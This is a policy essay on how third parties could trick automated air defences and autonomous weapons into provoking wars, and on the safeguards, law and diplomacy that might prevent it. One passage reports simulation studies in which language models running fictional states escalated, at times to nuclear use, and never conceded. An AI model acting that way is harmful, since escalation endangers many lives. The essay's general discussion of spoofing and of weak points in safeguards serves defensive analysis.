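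A list of such cases makes restraint look more reliable than it is, because historians usually discuss incidents that grew into wars as causes of those wars, so the list leaves them out. On the night of 4 August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported an attack by North Vietnamese boats, based largely on radar and sonar contacts that were almost certainly false. American aircraft bombed North Vietnam within a day, and on 7 August Congress passed a resolution authorizing the president to use force. No third party was involved, and President Lyndon Johnson's officials had drafted a similar resolution months earlier. The reported attack mattered because the government was already considering a wider war. A third party trying to provoke a war would probably need to find governments in a similar position.

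### Blaming the machine

A leader who does not respond to an attack may look weak at home. Political scientists call this an audience cost, and it can be smaller when the attack is attributed to a machine's error. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys (2018) imagines a Russian air-defence battery shooting down a Turkish military jet with several politicians on board. Russia suspects a malfunction, but nobody can confirm it. The United States, under pressure to support its ally, could use the doubt about who is to blame to argue that a military response is not required.

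Such an excuse can work even if it is false. After Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone on 20 June 2019, President Trump suggested that someone "loose and stupid" had done it by mistake, although Iran said it had fired deliberately. Trump later said he had called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment because of the number of people it would have killed.

The drone also had no crew, which The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues kept the shootdown from starting a wider war. It discusses wargames by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg in which players retaliated less for a lost drone than for a lost crew. C4ISRNET's *One drone down and the new nuance of escalation* (2019) cites another wargame in which states readily shot down each other's drones with little risk of a backlash. A catalyst that tricks a battery into destroying a drone may therefore achieve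 very little. However, Leys expects governments to send uncrewed aircraft on patrols they would not risk with pilots, which could make incidents more common as well as less dangerous.

In March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile that landed in Pakistan without killing anyone. India blamed a technical malfunction two days later, but after an inquiry it dismissed three officers for not following procedures. Pakistan demanded a joint investigation and did not fire back. This was an unusually good test of whether calling an attack an accident can prevent retaliation, since both countries have nuclear weapons and a long history of fighting. But relations were fairly calm at the time, and Pakistan might have interpreted the missile differently in February 2019, when the two air forces were bombing each other's territory.

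A government that attacked on purpose also has good reason to blame a malfunction. If every government would make this claim whether or not it was true, the claim should not change anyone's mind. The other side would keep its existing beliefs, which are likely to be hostile in a crisis. To be believed, a government telling the truth would have to offer something that a deliberate attacker would be reluctant to provide, such as access to the battery's records.

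Those records may not survive. In another of Leys's scenarios, an autonomous American aircraft attacks a Chinese air-defence radar in the South China Sea and both are destroyed, along with the data that would have explained the attack. Each side accuses the other, and a war begins. After a ceasefire, American underwater drones that have lost contact with their commanders sink a Chinese cruiser, and China breaks off negotiations. Leys chose these outcomes, so they are not evidence of what would happen. But the sinking illustrates how leaders who want to stop fighting may be unable to stop their weapons, a problem that an apology cannot solve.

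### The framed party's view

A provoked engagement is harder to explain than an ordinary accident because the framed party knows that it did nothing. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, observes that a threatened state's response can look to its rival like unprovoked malice. This usually happens because the rival underestimates how threatening its own behaviour was. When a third party has staged the provocation, the framed party has not provoked anyone, so it can even more easily mistake the response for malice.

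If the framed party's defences also respond automatically, several shots may follow before anyone can offer an explanation. Suppose each shot has a probability *q* of triggering another from the other side. The chance of at least *n* further shots is then *qⁿ*, and the average number of further shots is *q* / (1 − *q*). If *q* is 0.3, the average is less than one and the chance of ten or more is negligible. If *q* is 0.9, the average is nine and the chance of ten or more is 35 percent. Small changes in the response rules could therefore greatly change the number of people killed.

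Such a chain would still end when the weapons ran out of ammunition or targets, or when people switched them off. It would not be a war by itself, but both governments would have more deaths to explain and would agree less about who started it.

Automated systems could also interfere with attempts to stop the fighting. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird warns that a weapon programmed to exploit every opportunity might treat a pause meant as restraint as a chance to attack. It might also misclassify a show of resolve as preparation for an attack. Laird adds that fear of losing a war fought at machine speed could tempt a government to strike first. Humans would make that decision, and their fear could persist after the original incident had been explained.

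### RAND's wargame

RAND, an American research organization, tested some of these ideas in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players fought a conventional conflict with both crewed and uncrewed systems, and could choose how much autonomy to give them.

In RAND's game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed the autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment. The second finding may matter more for catalytic war, because it gives governments a political reason, as well as military ones, to turn on automatic responses in a crisis. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate.

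The game shows that players can lose control of a conflict in this way, but not how often real governments would. RAND called the study exploratory and recommended wargames with other scenarios. Wargame designers decide how quickly machines react and what they mistake for an attack, and those decisions affect how much escalation occurs. Players also know that nobody will die, so they may be more willing than real commanders to experiment with automatic settings.

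### AI models in simulated crises

More recently, in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, run eight fictional countries that could negotiate, trade, build up arms or attack. All five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in 21 simulated nuclear crises, each between two AI leaders. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of them. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none conceded or withdrew. If real leaders behaved like this, a provoked engagement would be extremely dangerous.

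There are several reasons not to assume that they would. The models' choices depend on their instructions and on which moves the designers allow. In another experiment, researchers gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The experts and the models broadly agreed but differed considerably on particular actions, and some models were more aggressive than others, depending also on their instructions. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a game in which AI players controlled two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows what causes AI players to escalate.

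People also escalate in such games. In *The Coming Storm*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, most human participants felt drawn to escalate even though they expected to gain little from it. An experiment with only AI players cannot show that they are more likely to escalate than people.

These studies are even weaker evidence about existing automated defences. The language models read a description of a crisis and chose a national strategy, which a Patriot battery does not do, so their tendency to make nuclear threats does not show whether a battery would fire at a false track. The results would matter more if governments asked such models for advice after an incident, though a person would still have to decide whether to follow it.

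### Whether an unintended strike permits self-defence

After a provoked engagement, the framed party may want to strike back and claim a legal right to do so. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter recognizes a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In a 2020 legal study, Leys argues that a strike by an autonomous weapon might not qualify as an armed attack if no commander directly ordered it.

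In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled in a case between Nicaragua and the United States that sending armed bands into another country can be an armed attack, but that merely supplying them with weapons is not. Leys starts from this ruling and asks whether an autonomous weapon is more like the fighters or the supplies. If a commander orders the weapon to shoot down another country's planes, the answer is easy, because delegating the aiming does not change the nature of the attack. If it fires without such an order, Leys compares it to a naval mine, which also strikes without anyone choosing the victim at that moment.

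In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice rejected Britain's claim that self-protection justified sweeping Albanian waters for mines after two British warships had been damaged by mines off Albania. In the Oil Platforms case of 2003, the court did not accept that the mining of the frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts in 1988 justified American attacks on Iranian oil platforms.

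Leys seems to go too far in taking these rulings to suggest that mines do not amount to an armed attack. The first case concerned a minesweeping operation, not a counterattack. In the second, the court expressly left open the possibility that mining a single warship could amount to an armed attack, and was not satisfied that Iran had laid the mine. That doubt about the evidence may be the more useful precedent for a catalytic incident, because a state claiming self-defence has to prove who attacked it.

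Leys finds another possible argument in a 2005 ruling by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which said that local border clashes between small infantry units are not armed attacks under the Charter, even if people die. Treating a minor unintended strike the same way would make the state that fired responsible for the harm without giving the other state a right to use force. In the imagined case of Northland and Southland, Southland could demand compensation for its aircraft and crew but could not lawfully bomb the battery.

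This rule might calm a crisis, but the war that led to the ruling is a reason for caution. In May 1998, Eritrea launched a large attack within a week of a small clash near the disputed town of Badme, and the resulting war killed tens of thousands of people. The Commission ruled years later that the clash had not justified the attack. The case is also a counterexample to the idea that governments normally let border incidents pass without escalating.

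The state that fired would also have legal problems, because an honest but mistaken belief that it was under attack is generally no defence. Northland could not escape responsibility just by proving that someone had deceived its radar. It might argue instead that a hacked or spoofed weapon was not acting on its behalf. Leys points out that this argument could help both sides avoid a war, but would also make it easier for states to deny responsibility for what their weapons do during one. Leys also discusses the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts", under which a state would pay compensation without having to accept moral blame.

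A court is unlikely to settle any of this during a crisis. The Oil Platforms judgment came 15 years after the mine exploded. Law is more likely to have an effect through military lawyers and public opinion. People who think their country has suffered an unlawful attack may be more willing to fight.

### False-flag accusations in the 2026 Iran war

The war between the United States and Iran gave governments an unusual reason to argue about who had launched a drone, because one American model closely copied an Iranian one. American forces used the LUCAS drone in the opening strikes. According to Defense One (2026), LUCAS is a near-copy of Iran's Shahed-136 and was originally meant to imitate it for training. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reports that the designers of LUCAS reverse-engineered the Shahed.

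In March, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, alleged that someone was using LUCAS drones to attack Arab countries so that Iran would get the blame. New Kerala's *Iran Accuses US, Israel of False-Flag Drone Attacks Using Copied Tech* (2026) relays a similar statement from Iran's military, which named attacks in Turkey, Kuwait and Iraq. The military cited foreign officials who had said some strikes did not come from Iran. If those officials were right, the United States, Israel or an Iranian-backed militia in a neighbouring country could have carried out those strikes.

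CENTCOM denied the accusation. The Signal's *CENTCOM* (2026) quotes its reply that American attack drones were hitting only Iranian military targets, while Iran had launched thousands of drones and missiles at its neighbours. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf* counted 1,422 drones and 246 missiles aimed at the United Arab Emirates alone between 1 and 8 March.

Iran acknowledged some attacks. In June, Bahrain said Iranian drones had struck it, and Iran said it had hit targets linked to American forces in response to air strikes on its coast, according to The National's *Bahrain struck by Iranian drones as US and Iran accuse each other* (2026). But that same month, Iran's foreign ministry accused the United States of staging a drone strike on Kuwait's airport to sell anti-drone systems, according to *US staged false‑flag drone strike on Kuwait airport to sell anti‑drone systems*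 (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster.

The accusations continued into November, when a drone strike in Kuwait killed two Italian technicians and Kuwait blamed Iran. A spokesman for Iran's armed forces rejected the charge, and Press TV's *Iran rejects Kuwait attack claims, warns of Israeli plot to drag US* (2026) alleged an Israeli plot to draw the United States and Europe into a wider war. Such a plot would be an attempt at catalytic escalation, with Israel as the catalyst and Iran as the framed party. On 30 November, Iran's foreign ministry called the strike suspicious and said it was not the region's first false-flag operation, according to Anadolu's *İran*.

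Iran has not published proof of any of these plots, and its accusations do not seem to have changed how its neighbours assigned blame. Bahrain and Kuwait continued to hold Iran responsible, which was reasonable given how many attacks it had launched. There is also no public evidence that a LUCAS drone hit an Arab country.

However, the same history of attacks would make a real false-flag operation unusually hard to notice. After more than 1,600 recorded drones and missiles in eight days, the Emirates would have had little reason to suspect anyone else of launching the next one. Baliga and colleagues model this advantage of hiding behind the usual suspect. Investigators might find American parts in the wreckage or trace the drone to a different launch site, but only if someone thought to check. Since the Gulf states were already under attack, one more drone would have been less likely to change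 their policy than a first strike in peacetime.

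## Safeguards against provoked engagements and what they cost

After a provoked engagement, two governments have to find out what happened while their citizens are angry and perhaps still under fire. Some safeguards make such an engagement less likely, while others limit the harm or preserve the evidence. All of them weaken the defence in some way, usually by slowing it or reducing its ability to stop a real attack, and a third party who knows about a safeguard can plan around it. Armed forces publish very little about how well these safeguards work against deliberate deception, so most judgments about them have to start from how they are designed to work.

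### Requiring different sensors to agree

A false echo that fools one radar may not fool an infrared camera or a second radar some distance away. The designers of a defence with all three sensors have to decide how many must detect the same target before it fires.

In a hypothetical example, each sensor detects 95 percent of real missiles. A catalyst can fool the nearest radar every time, but the camera and the distant radar each have an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly confirming the fake.

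| Rule for firing | Real missiles engaged | Fakes that draw fire |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest radar alone | 95% | 100% |
| Any two of the three | 99% | 10% |
| All three | 86% | 0.25% |

Requiring any two of the three sensors to agree stops more fakes and misses fewer real missiles than relying on one radar, although the extra equipment costs money. Requiring all three to agree stops almost every fake, but the battery would fail to engage one real missile in seven.

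Checking also takes time. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second needs 80 seconds to cover 20 kilometres, so a five-second check uses little of the time available. A missile flying four times as fast covers the same distance in 20 seconds, and the same check takes a quarter of that time.

Fog and low cloud can blind the camera. To avoid missing an attack, commanders may then rely on the nearest radar alone, which would let a catalyst wait for bad weather. If fog covers the site on one morning in five, the camera protects the battery on 80 percent of mornings, but the catalyst has to wait only about five days for an opportunity.

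A real object, such as a cheap drone with an engine, would get past all three sensors.

### Proving who sent a signal

Cryptography can make identification signals hard to forge. A radar station sends an aircraft a random number, the aircraft combines it with a secret key, and the station checks the answer by doing the same calculation. Someone who records an answer cannot reuse it, because the station sends a different number each time. Similarly, the sender on a data link attaches a short code calculated from the message and a secret key, so if someone without the key changes a track's position or label, the code no longer matches. A time stamp lets the receiver reject old messages.

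These methods stop an outsider from inserting false tracks into a network or giving a hostile aircraft a friendly identity. They don't protect against false radar echoes, because real echoes carry no code that would distinguish them from false ones.

A missing reply also remains weak evidence of an enemy, as the loss of the Tornado in Iraq showed. If the firing rule treats a missing reply as evidence of an enemy, a catalyst can jam the replies without forging anything. Commanders could tell crews to ignore missing replies during jamming, but a real attacker could then use jamming as cover.

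Keys are also a burden to manage. Every aircraft, ship and battery needs the current ones, and a friendly unit that misses a change appears as unidentified. On a contested border, the neighbour's aircraft do not have the keys, and rival air forces are unlikely to share them. They could exchange flight plans instead, which would help to explain routine patrols, but either side might file a false one.

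### Limits on area, time and number of shots

Limits reduce the harm a system can do when someone fools it, though they do not help it recognize a fake. An area limit might block any engagement beyond the border and make interceptors destroy themselves before crossing it. A third party seeking to provoke a conflict would then need a victim on the defender's own side. The limit would also shorten the system's reach. A battery 10 kilometres behind the border would have 40 seconds to stop an incoming missile flying at 250 metres per second once it crossed the border, however early the radar had detected it.

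Time limits matter because alert settings tend to outlast the reason for them. A battery could return to its peacetime setting after 12 hours unless a commander renewed the alert, so that a small raid would not leave it ready to fire for days. But commanders may renew by habit, and a catalyst can stage the raid an hour before the deception. A 2012 US directive on autonomy in weapons, which Leys quotes, set a related limit for single engagements. It required a weapon to finish an engagement within the time its commander intended, or else stop or request an operator's input before continuing.

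A limit on the number of shots is most useful when two automated systems could fire at each other. In the earlier example, where each shot had a 90 percent chance of triggering another, an average of nine more followed the first. If each side's system could fire only twice before a person had to approve more, at most three shots could follow the first, and the average would fall to about 2.4 (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³). The limit would have to cover the whole network, because ten batteries that could each fire once without approval could still fire ten shots within a minute.

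This protection weakens the defense in a real war. A system limited to four shots could not stop all of an attack by twenty missiles, and an enemy could use up the four with decoys before sending anything armed. Designers could lift the limit automatically when many objects appear at once, but a catalyst with access to the network might then create many false tracks instead of one.

### Software that flags unfamiliar tracks

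A classifier normally assigns each track to one of its categories, even if none fits well. Additional software can measure how much a track differs from earlier examples and send the unusual ones to a person. A simple version stores the speed, height, size and path of thousands of past tracks and flags anything outside the range that covers 99 percent of them. At 1,000 harmless tracks a day, an operator would review about ten. Narrowing the range to 90 percent would raise that to about 100.

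Such software might have helped when Iron Dome apparently mistook machine-gun bullets for rockets, since bullets are much smaller than rockets and lose speed differently. It is less promising against a deliberate spoof, because a catalyst can avoid being flagged by imitating the most ordinary missile in the enemy's arsenal.

A flag for unfamiliar tracks would also mark a missile that the enemy has never used before. If the flag makes the battery hold its fire, the defence may fail on the first night of a war. If it only displays a warning, a hurried operator may ignore it. Puscas lists attacks on availability, which try to make a system unusable, among the security risks of AI. Flooding a battery with unfamiliar tracks could have that effect, because a person would have to review each one while a real attack approached.

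### Drones that take the first hit

Leys proposed four rules for autonomous weapons in a crisis, a period of high tension before either side has attacked. One would require a swarm of unmanned weapons to take the first hit before firing back, unless human life was at risk. The US military has tested a swarm of about 100 small Perdix drones, released from a fighter jet. A swarm like that can keep operating after losing several drones, unlike a single expensive aircraft that is lost once it is shot down.

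In Leys's example, a swarm is patrolling a disputed border when a missile battery's radar locks on to it. The swarm's software calculates that an incoming missile will destroy 5 to 10 percent of the drones. The drones may take evasive action, but may not fire at the missile or the launch site until the missile has exploded. The same rule would apply if they detected a child pointing what looked like a rocket-propelled grenade at them. A human pilot might shoot in self-defence, but the drones have no lives to protect.

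Waiting for a hit before responding is a very good safeguard against a phantom attack, because a phantom attack does no damage. It also gives people a little time to intervene and lets the swarm base its response on actual damage. Leys thinks the rule would only marginally reduce fighting ability. That seems right for one incident but less so for a long confrontation, since an enemy who knows the swarm won't act until it is hit could strike every week. If each hit destroyed 10 percent of the remaining drones, fewer than half would be left after seven hits.

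A catalyst could respond by firing a real missile from the framed party's territory. The swarm would absorb the hit and then have permission to attack the launch site. A catalyst could also exploit the exception for human life by making the attack appear to threaten people. That exception is hard to avoid, because Leys argues that the law allows more force to protect people than machines, and because a battery guarding a city could not wait for the first missile to land. The rule would therefore do little for the crewed ships and batteries that make up most air defences.

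### Telling a weapon whether there is a war

An autonomous weapon that has lost contact with its commanders may not detect that a war has ended, or that a crisis never became one. Leys's second rule would give it two settings that commanders could switch between by remote signal. During hostilities, the weapon could attack any lawful military target. Otherwise it could fire only under the *Caroline* standard, a test of self-defence from an 1842 letter by the American secretary of state Daniel Webster. Webster wrote that the need to act must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

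The signal needs very little bandwidth. Leys imagines a country that has lost its satellites but can still reach its unmanned submarines by very low frequency radio. The radio link would not be enough to steer them, but it could carry the message that the fighting had stopped. A submarine that met an enemy destroyer could then attack only if the destroyer posed an immediate threat.

The obvious way to exploit this is to forge the signal. Leys answers that protecting the signal is a harder version of a problem navies already face when they send launch codes to submarines, and that a military without basic communications security would probably lose the war anyway. But a catalyst might need to succeed only once. One precaution would be to require codes from two separate commands to switch to the wartime setting, but only one authenticated message to restore the peacetime setting. Requiring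 two codes would delay the switch when a real war began.

Leys also wants weapons to be able to report back over the link that an armed attack has begun. This could help commanders, but a spoofed weapon would send a false report. If that report automatically switched other weapons to their wartime setting, one deception could affect the whole force.

The third rule covers a complete loss of contact. In Leys's example, a submarine returns to its defensive setting if 72 hours pass without confirmation that hostilities continue. It can still protect itself but stops looking for targets, so someone who cuts a weapon's communications eventually makes it less dangerous. The Soviet Perimeter system reportedly did the opposite, moving closer to a launch when the high command went silent.

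An enemy could exploit this safeguard by jamming communications for 72 hours and then sailing past. Leys accepts that a weapon may hold its fire when attacking would be legal and useful, and considers that better than an illegal attack after a ceasefire. The length of the delay is also a choice. Seventy-two hours may suit a submarine in a distant sea, but on a tense land border it would leave a weapon in its wartime setting far longer than most of the Korean exchanges of fire lasted.

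### Saving the data before firing

Leys's last rule would require a weapon to save all the data behind its decision before it fires in self-defence. Leys calls this the "orange box" rule, after the colour of aircraft flight recorders, and suggests sending the data to another friendly system in case the weapon is destroyed. If a Harpy drone had attacked a school, investigators could use the data to check whether someone had put a targeting radar on the roof.

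The rule does not stop the shot it records, but it may prevent a repeat. Engineers who can see how an intruder got in can close the same gap in other weapons. The records would also give a state evidence that it was not in control of a hacked weapon. Leys suggests that, during the event, nearby weapons could compare a suspect weapon's reports with their own observations and destroy it if the two do not match. That could stop a hijacked drone, but a catalyst might trick a swarm into destroying its own healthy members.

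If the system saves only the finished track, it records a successful spoof as an attack. The raw signals are more useful because they may show that the echoes came from a hillside transmitter. However, they take up much more space, and sending them from a hidden drone or submarine could reveal its position. Leys admits to partly assuming that the software's reasoning will be clear enough to help an investigator.

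The other government also has to believe the data. A state could deposit a digital fingerprint of each recording with a neutral body at the time of the incident. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but any later change to the recording would produce a different fingerprint. A match would show that nobody had edited the recording since the deposit, though not that the sensor had detected something real. To prove the match, the state would still have to hand over the recording, which might expose how its radar works.

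Leys says little about enforcement and expects countries to follow the rules mainly because unwanted wars do so much harm. That incentive may be enough in peacetime, but a government that expects an attack within hours will be tempted to switch off anything that slows its weapons.

### Interception and retaliation

An interceptor targets the object the radar is tracking, and if that object is a rocket, destroying it protects people no matter who sent it. Return fire is aimed at the place the rocket seems to have come from, and whether it is justified depends on who was there and whose orders they were following.

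Suppose a government is 99 percent sure that an attack is real and, if it is, 95 percent sure of the launch site. If it is right about both, it puts the chance that the army controlling that site was responsible at 60 percent. The chance that return fire would punish the right party is then about 56 percent (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.6). Perfect sensors would raise this only to 60 percent, because most of the doubt is about who was responsible.

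Delay also does less harm to return fire than to interception, since an interceptor launched a minute late is usually useless. If an enemy launcher needs ten minutes to reload, a commander who takes five minutes to decide whether to fire back may lose little, but one who takes an hour may face several more salvos.

These differences support automating interception while leaving retaliation to a human decision. Interception can still cause a catastrophe. The Vincennes and the Tor crew near Tehran both shot down airliners while attempting interception, and the missile that killed two people in Przewodów was probably an interceptor that missed. Automatic interception is safest against small rockets and shells, because they cannot carry people. Some cruise missiles and armed drones fly at the same speeds as crewed aircraft, which makes them harder to tell apart, but a defence that waits for a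 person to check those targets will probably stop fewer of them.

A catalyst facing this arrangement could still try to get an airliner or a military jet shot down. It could also send more rockets than the defence can stop, so that some kill people and leaders come under pressure to retaliate. The catalyst would then again have to deceive a government, which may be harder but is far from impossible.

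A government can also scale its reply to its confidence about who was responsible. With weak evidence, it might only protest and ask for an investigation. With better evidence, it might fire at empty ground, as South Korea did in 2015, and attack the launcher only when independent evidence identified its owner. The model by Baliga and colleagues also supports holding back after ambiguous signals. The government has to be confident about who gave the order, not just where the launch site was.

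When a government scales its response to its confidence about who attacked, attackers who hide well receive milder replies than those who do not. Publishing the scale would make this worse by showing attackers how much ambiguity they need. A third party trying to provoke a conflict would instead try to supply unusually clear evidence against the party it is framing, so the government should be wary of evidence that anyone could have planted.

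### The American directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on these questions, aims to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with the current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023). The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that the 2012 version listed enemy cyberattacks among the possible causes of such failures, alongside human error, malfunctions and lost communications, so it covered some of what a catalyst might do. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 version sets requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems but does not ban any particular weapon.

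According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September, but no new text appears to be public, so the 2023 version may still apply.

The memorandum's stated purpose was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week after it appeared, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if a revision shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to use their judgment. This concern applies strongly to provocation, because deliberately trying to fool a weapon is among the slower and more specialized kinds of testing, and a weapon can pass ordinary trials without it.

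CSIS wants the updated directive to treat the whole chain from sensor to shot as a weapon system in its own right, which would suit this problem because a catalyst can interfere at any point in the chain. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for keeping the existing framework and tightening its definitions, since people often use terms for different degrees of autonomy interchangeably.

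### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 pledge is broader because "informing" a decision could include processing warning data. The Biden-Xi statement would allow software to interpret all sensor data as long as a person gave the order, so a third party could still try to deceive that person through the software. Russia is not known to have made a comparable pledge.

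None of these statements includes a way to check compliance, and militaries already use AI in the work leading up to a decision. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helped to analyse large amounts of data (Arms Control Association, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026). The association worries that the faster pace of work with AI could weaken human oversight of both a decision and the plans behind it.

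The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until countries have eliminated nuclear weapons, according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The resolution is not binding. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. An opposing vote does not by itself show that a country plans to automate a launch, because a government can promise to keep control of its own weapons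 and still reject a UN demand about how to do it.

At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control of all weapons. All nine countries that have or probably have nuclear weapons boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

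### The November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons

Most of the systems that a third party could realistically provoke are conventional. The main forum for rules about them is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries and decides by consensus. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to work on "an international instrument" over the next two years. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the text uses "elaborate" because some countries objected to "negotiate".

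About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). A diplomat whose country supported new laws called the result disappointing but said it could have been much worse. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots said the mandate set out no clear path to a binding agreement. By its count, 163 states have supported a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). But even a large majority cannot overrule objections in a forum that needs consensus.

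Even a successful agreement might miss the problem of provocation. The conference president, Julien Thoni, said that the next stage should work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows with restrictions. That law governs how countries fight, not how a war begins, which is what a catalyst exploits. Leys found the same gap in the papers that the United States, Russia and China submitted to earlier rounds of the talks. China warned that autonomous weapons could make wars easier to start, but did not discuss when such a weapon may fire in self-defence. Limits on where and for how long a weapon operates, and requirements for human supervision, could still help if the new agreement included them for humanitarian reasons.

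### The border track again

In the invented border dispute, an armed group sent Northland's radar false echoes that looked like a missile leaving a Southland patrol aircraft. Northland's battery fired, and the interceptor destroyed the real aircraft on Southland's side of the border, killing two people.

On a clear morning, an infrared camera would have shown the patrol aircraft's engines but no heat from a missile, and a distant radar would have found nothing at the missile's supposed position. A battery that required two of its three sensors to detect a missile would probably not have fired. In fog, the group would still have had to deceive the distant radar with a second, carefully timed transmitter. An armed group may be unable to do this, although a state could.

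Authentication would have kept the group from altering the battery's flight data, but it would not have exposed the false echoes. Neither Southland's patrol nor a real Southland missile would have Northland's codes, so the battery should have expected no reply from either. Software that flags unfamiliar tracks might also have passed the false track, because the group had copied a typical missile. The software could have taken into account that the patrol had flown hundreds of times without launching anything, but that would also be true before a real surprise attack.

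Three of Leys's rules would not have stopped the shot. The battery has a crew, so the exception for human life applies. It was in contact with its commanders and already on its peacetime setting, which still allows self-defence against a missile that seems about to hit. The saved data would have helped afterwards by showing the direction of the echoes and when the interceptor's seeker picked up a different object. Northland could have offered this data to Southland with an apology.

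An area limit would have saved the aircraft even if every sensor had been deceived, because the interceptor would have destroyed itself at the border. The group would then have had to bring a victim across the border, perhaps by feeding false navigation signals to the patrol. Pilots who can see the ridge below them would be harder to misdirect than a drone. A 12-hour limit on the alert might also have worked, since the raid that raised it took place the evening before, but the group could have attacked at dawn instead.

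If Southland's guns had needed a human order to fire back, its leaders would have had time to ask why Northland had fired, and perhaps to see Northland's recordings.

Sensor checks would not help if the group instead crossed the ridge and fired real rockets from Southland's territory. Northland could shoot the rockets down automatically with little risk to anyone in Southland, but its commanders would still have to decide whether to shell the launch site.
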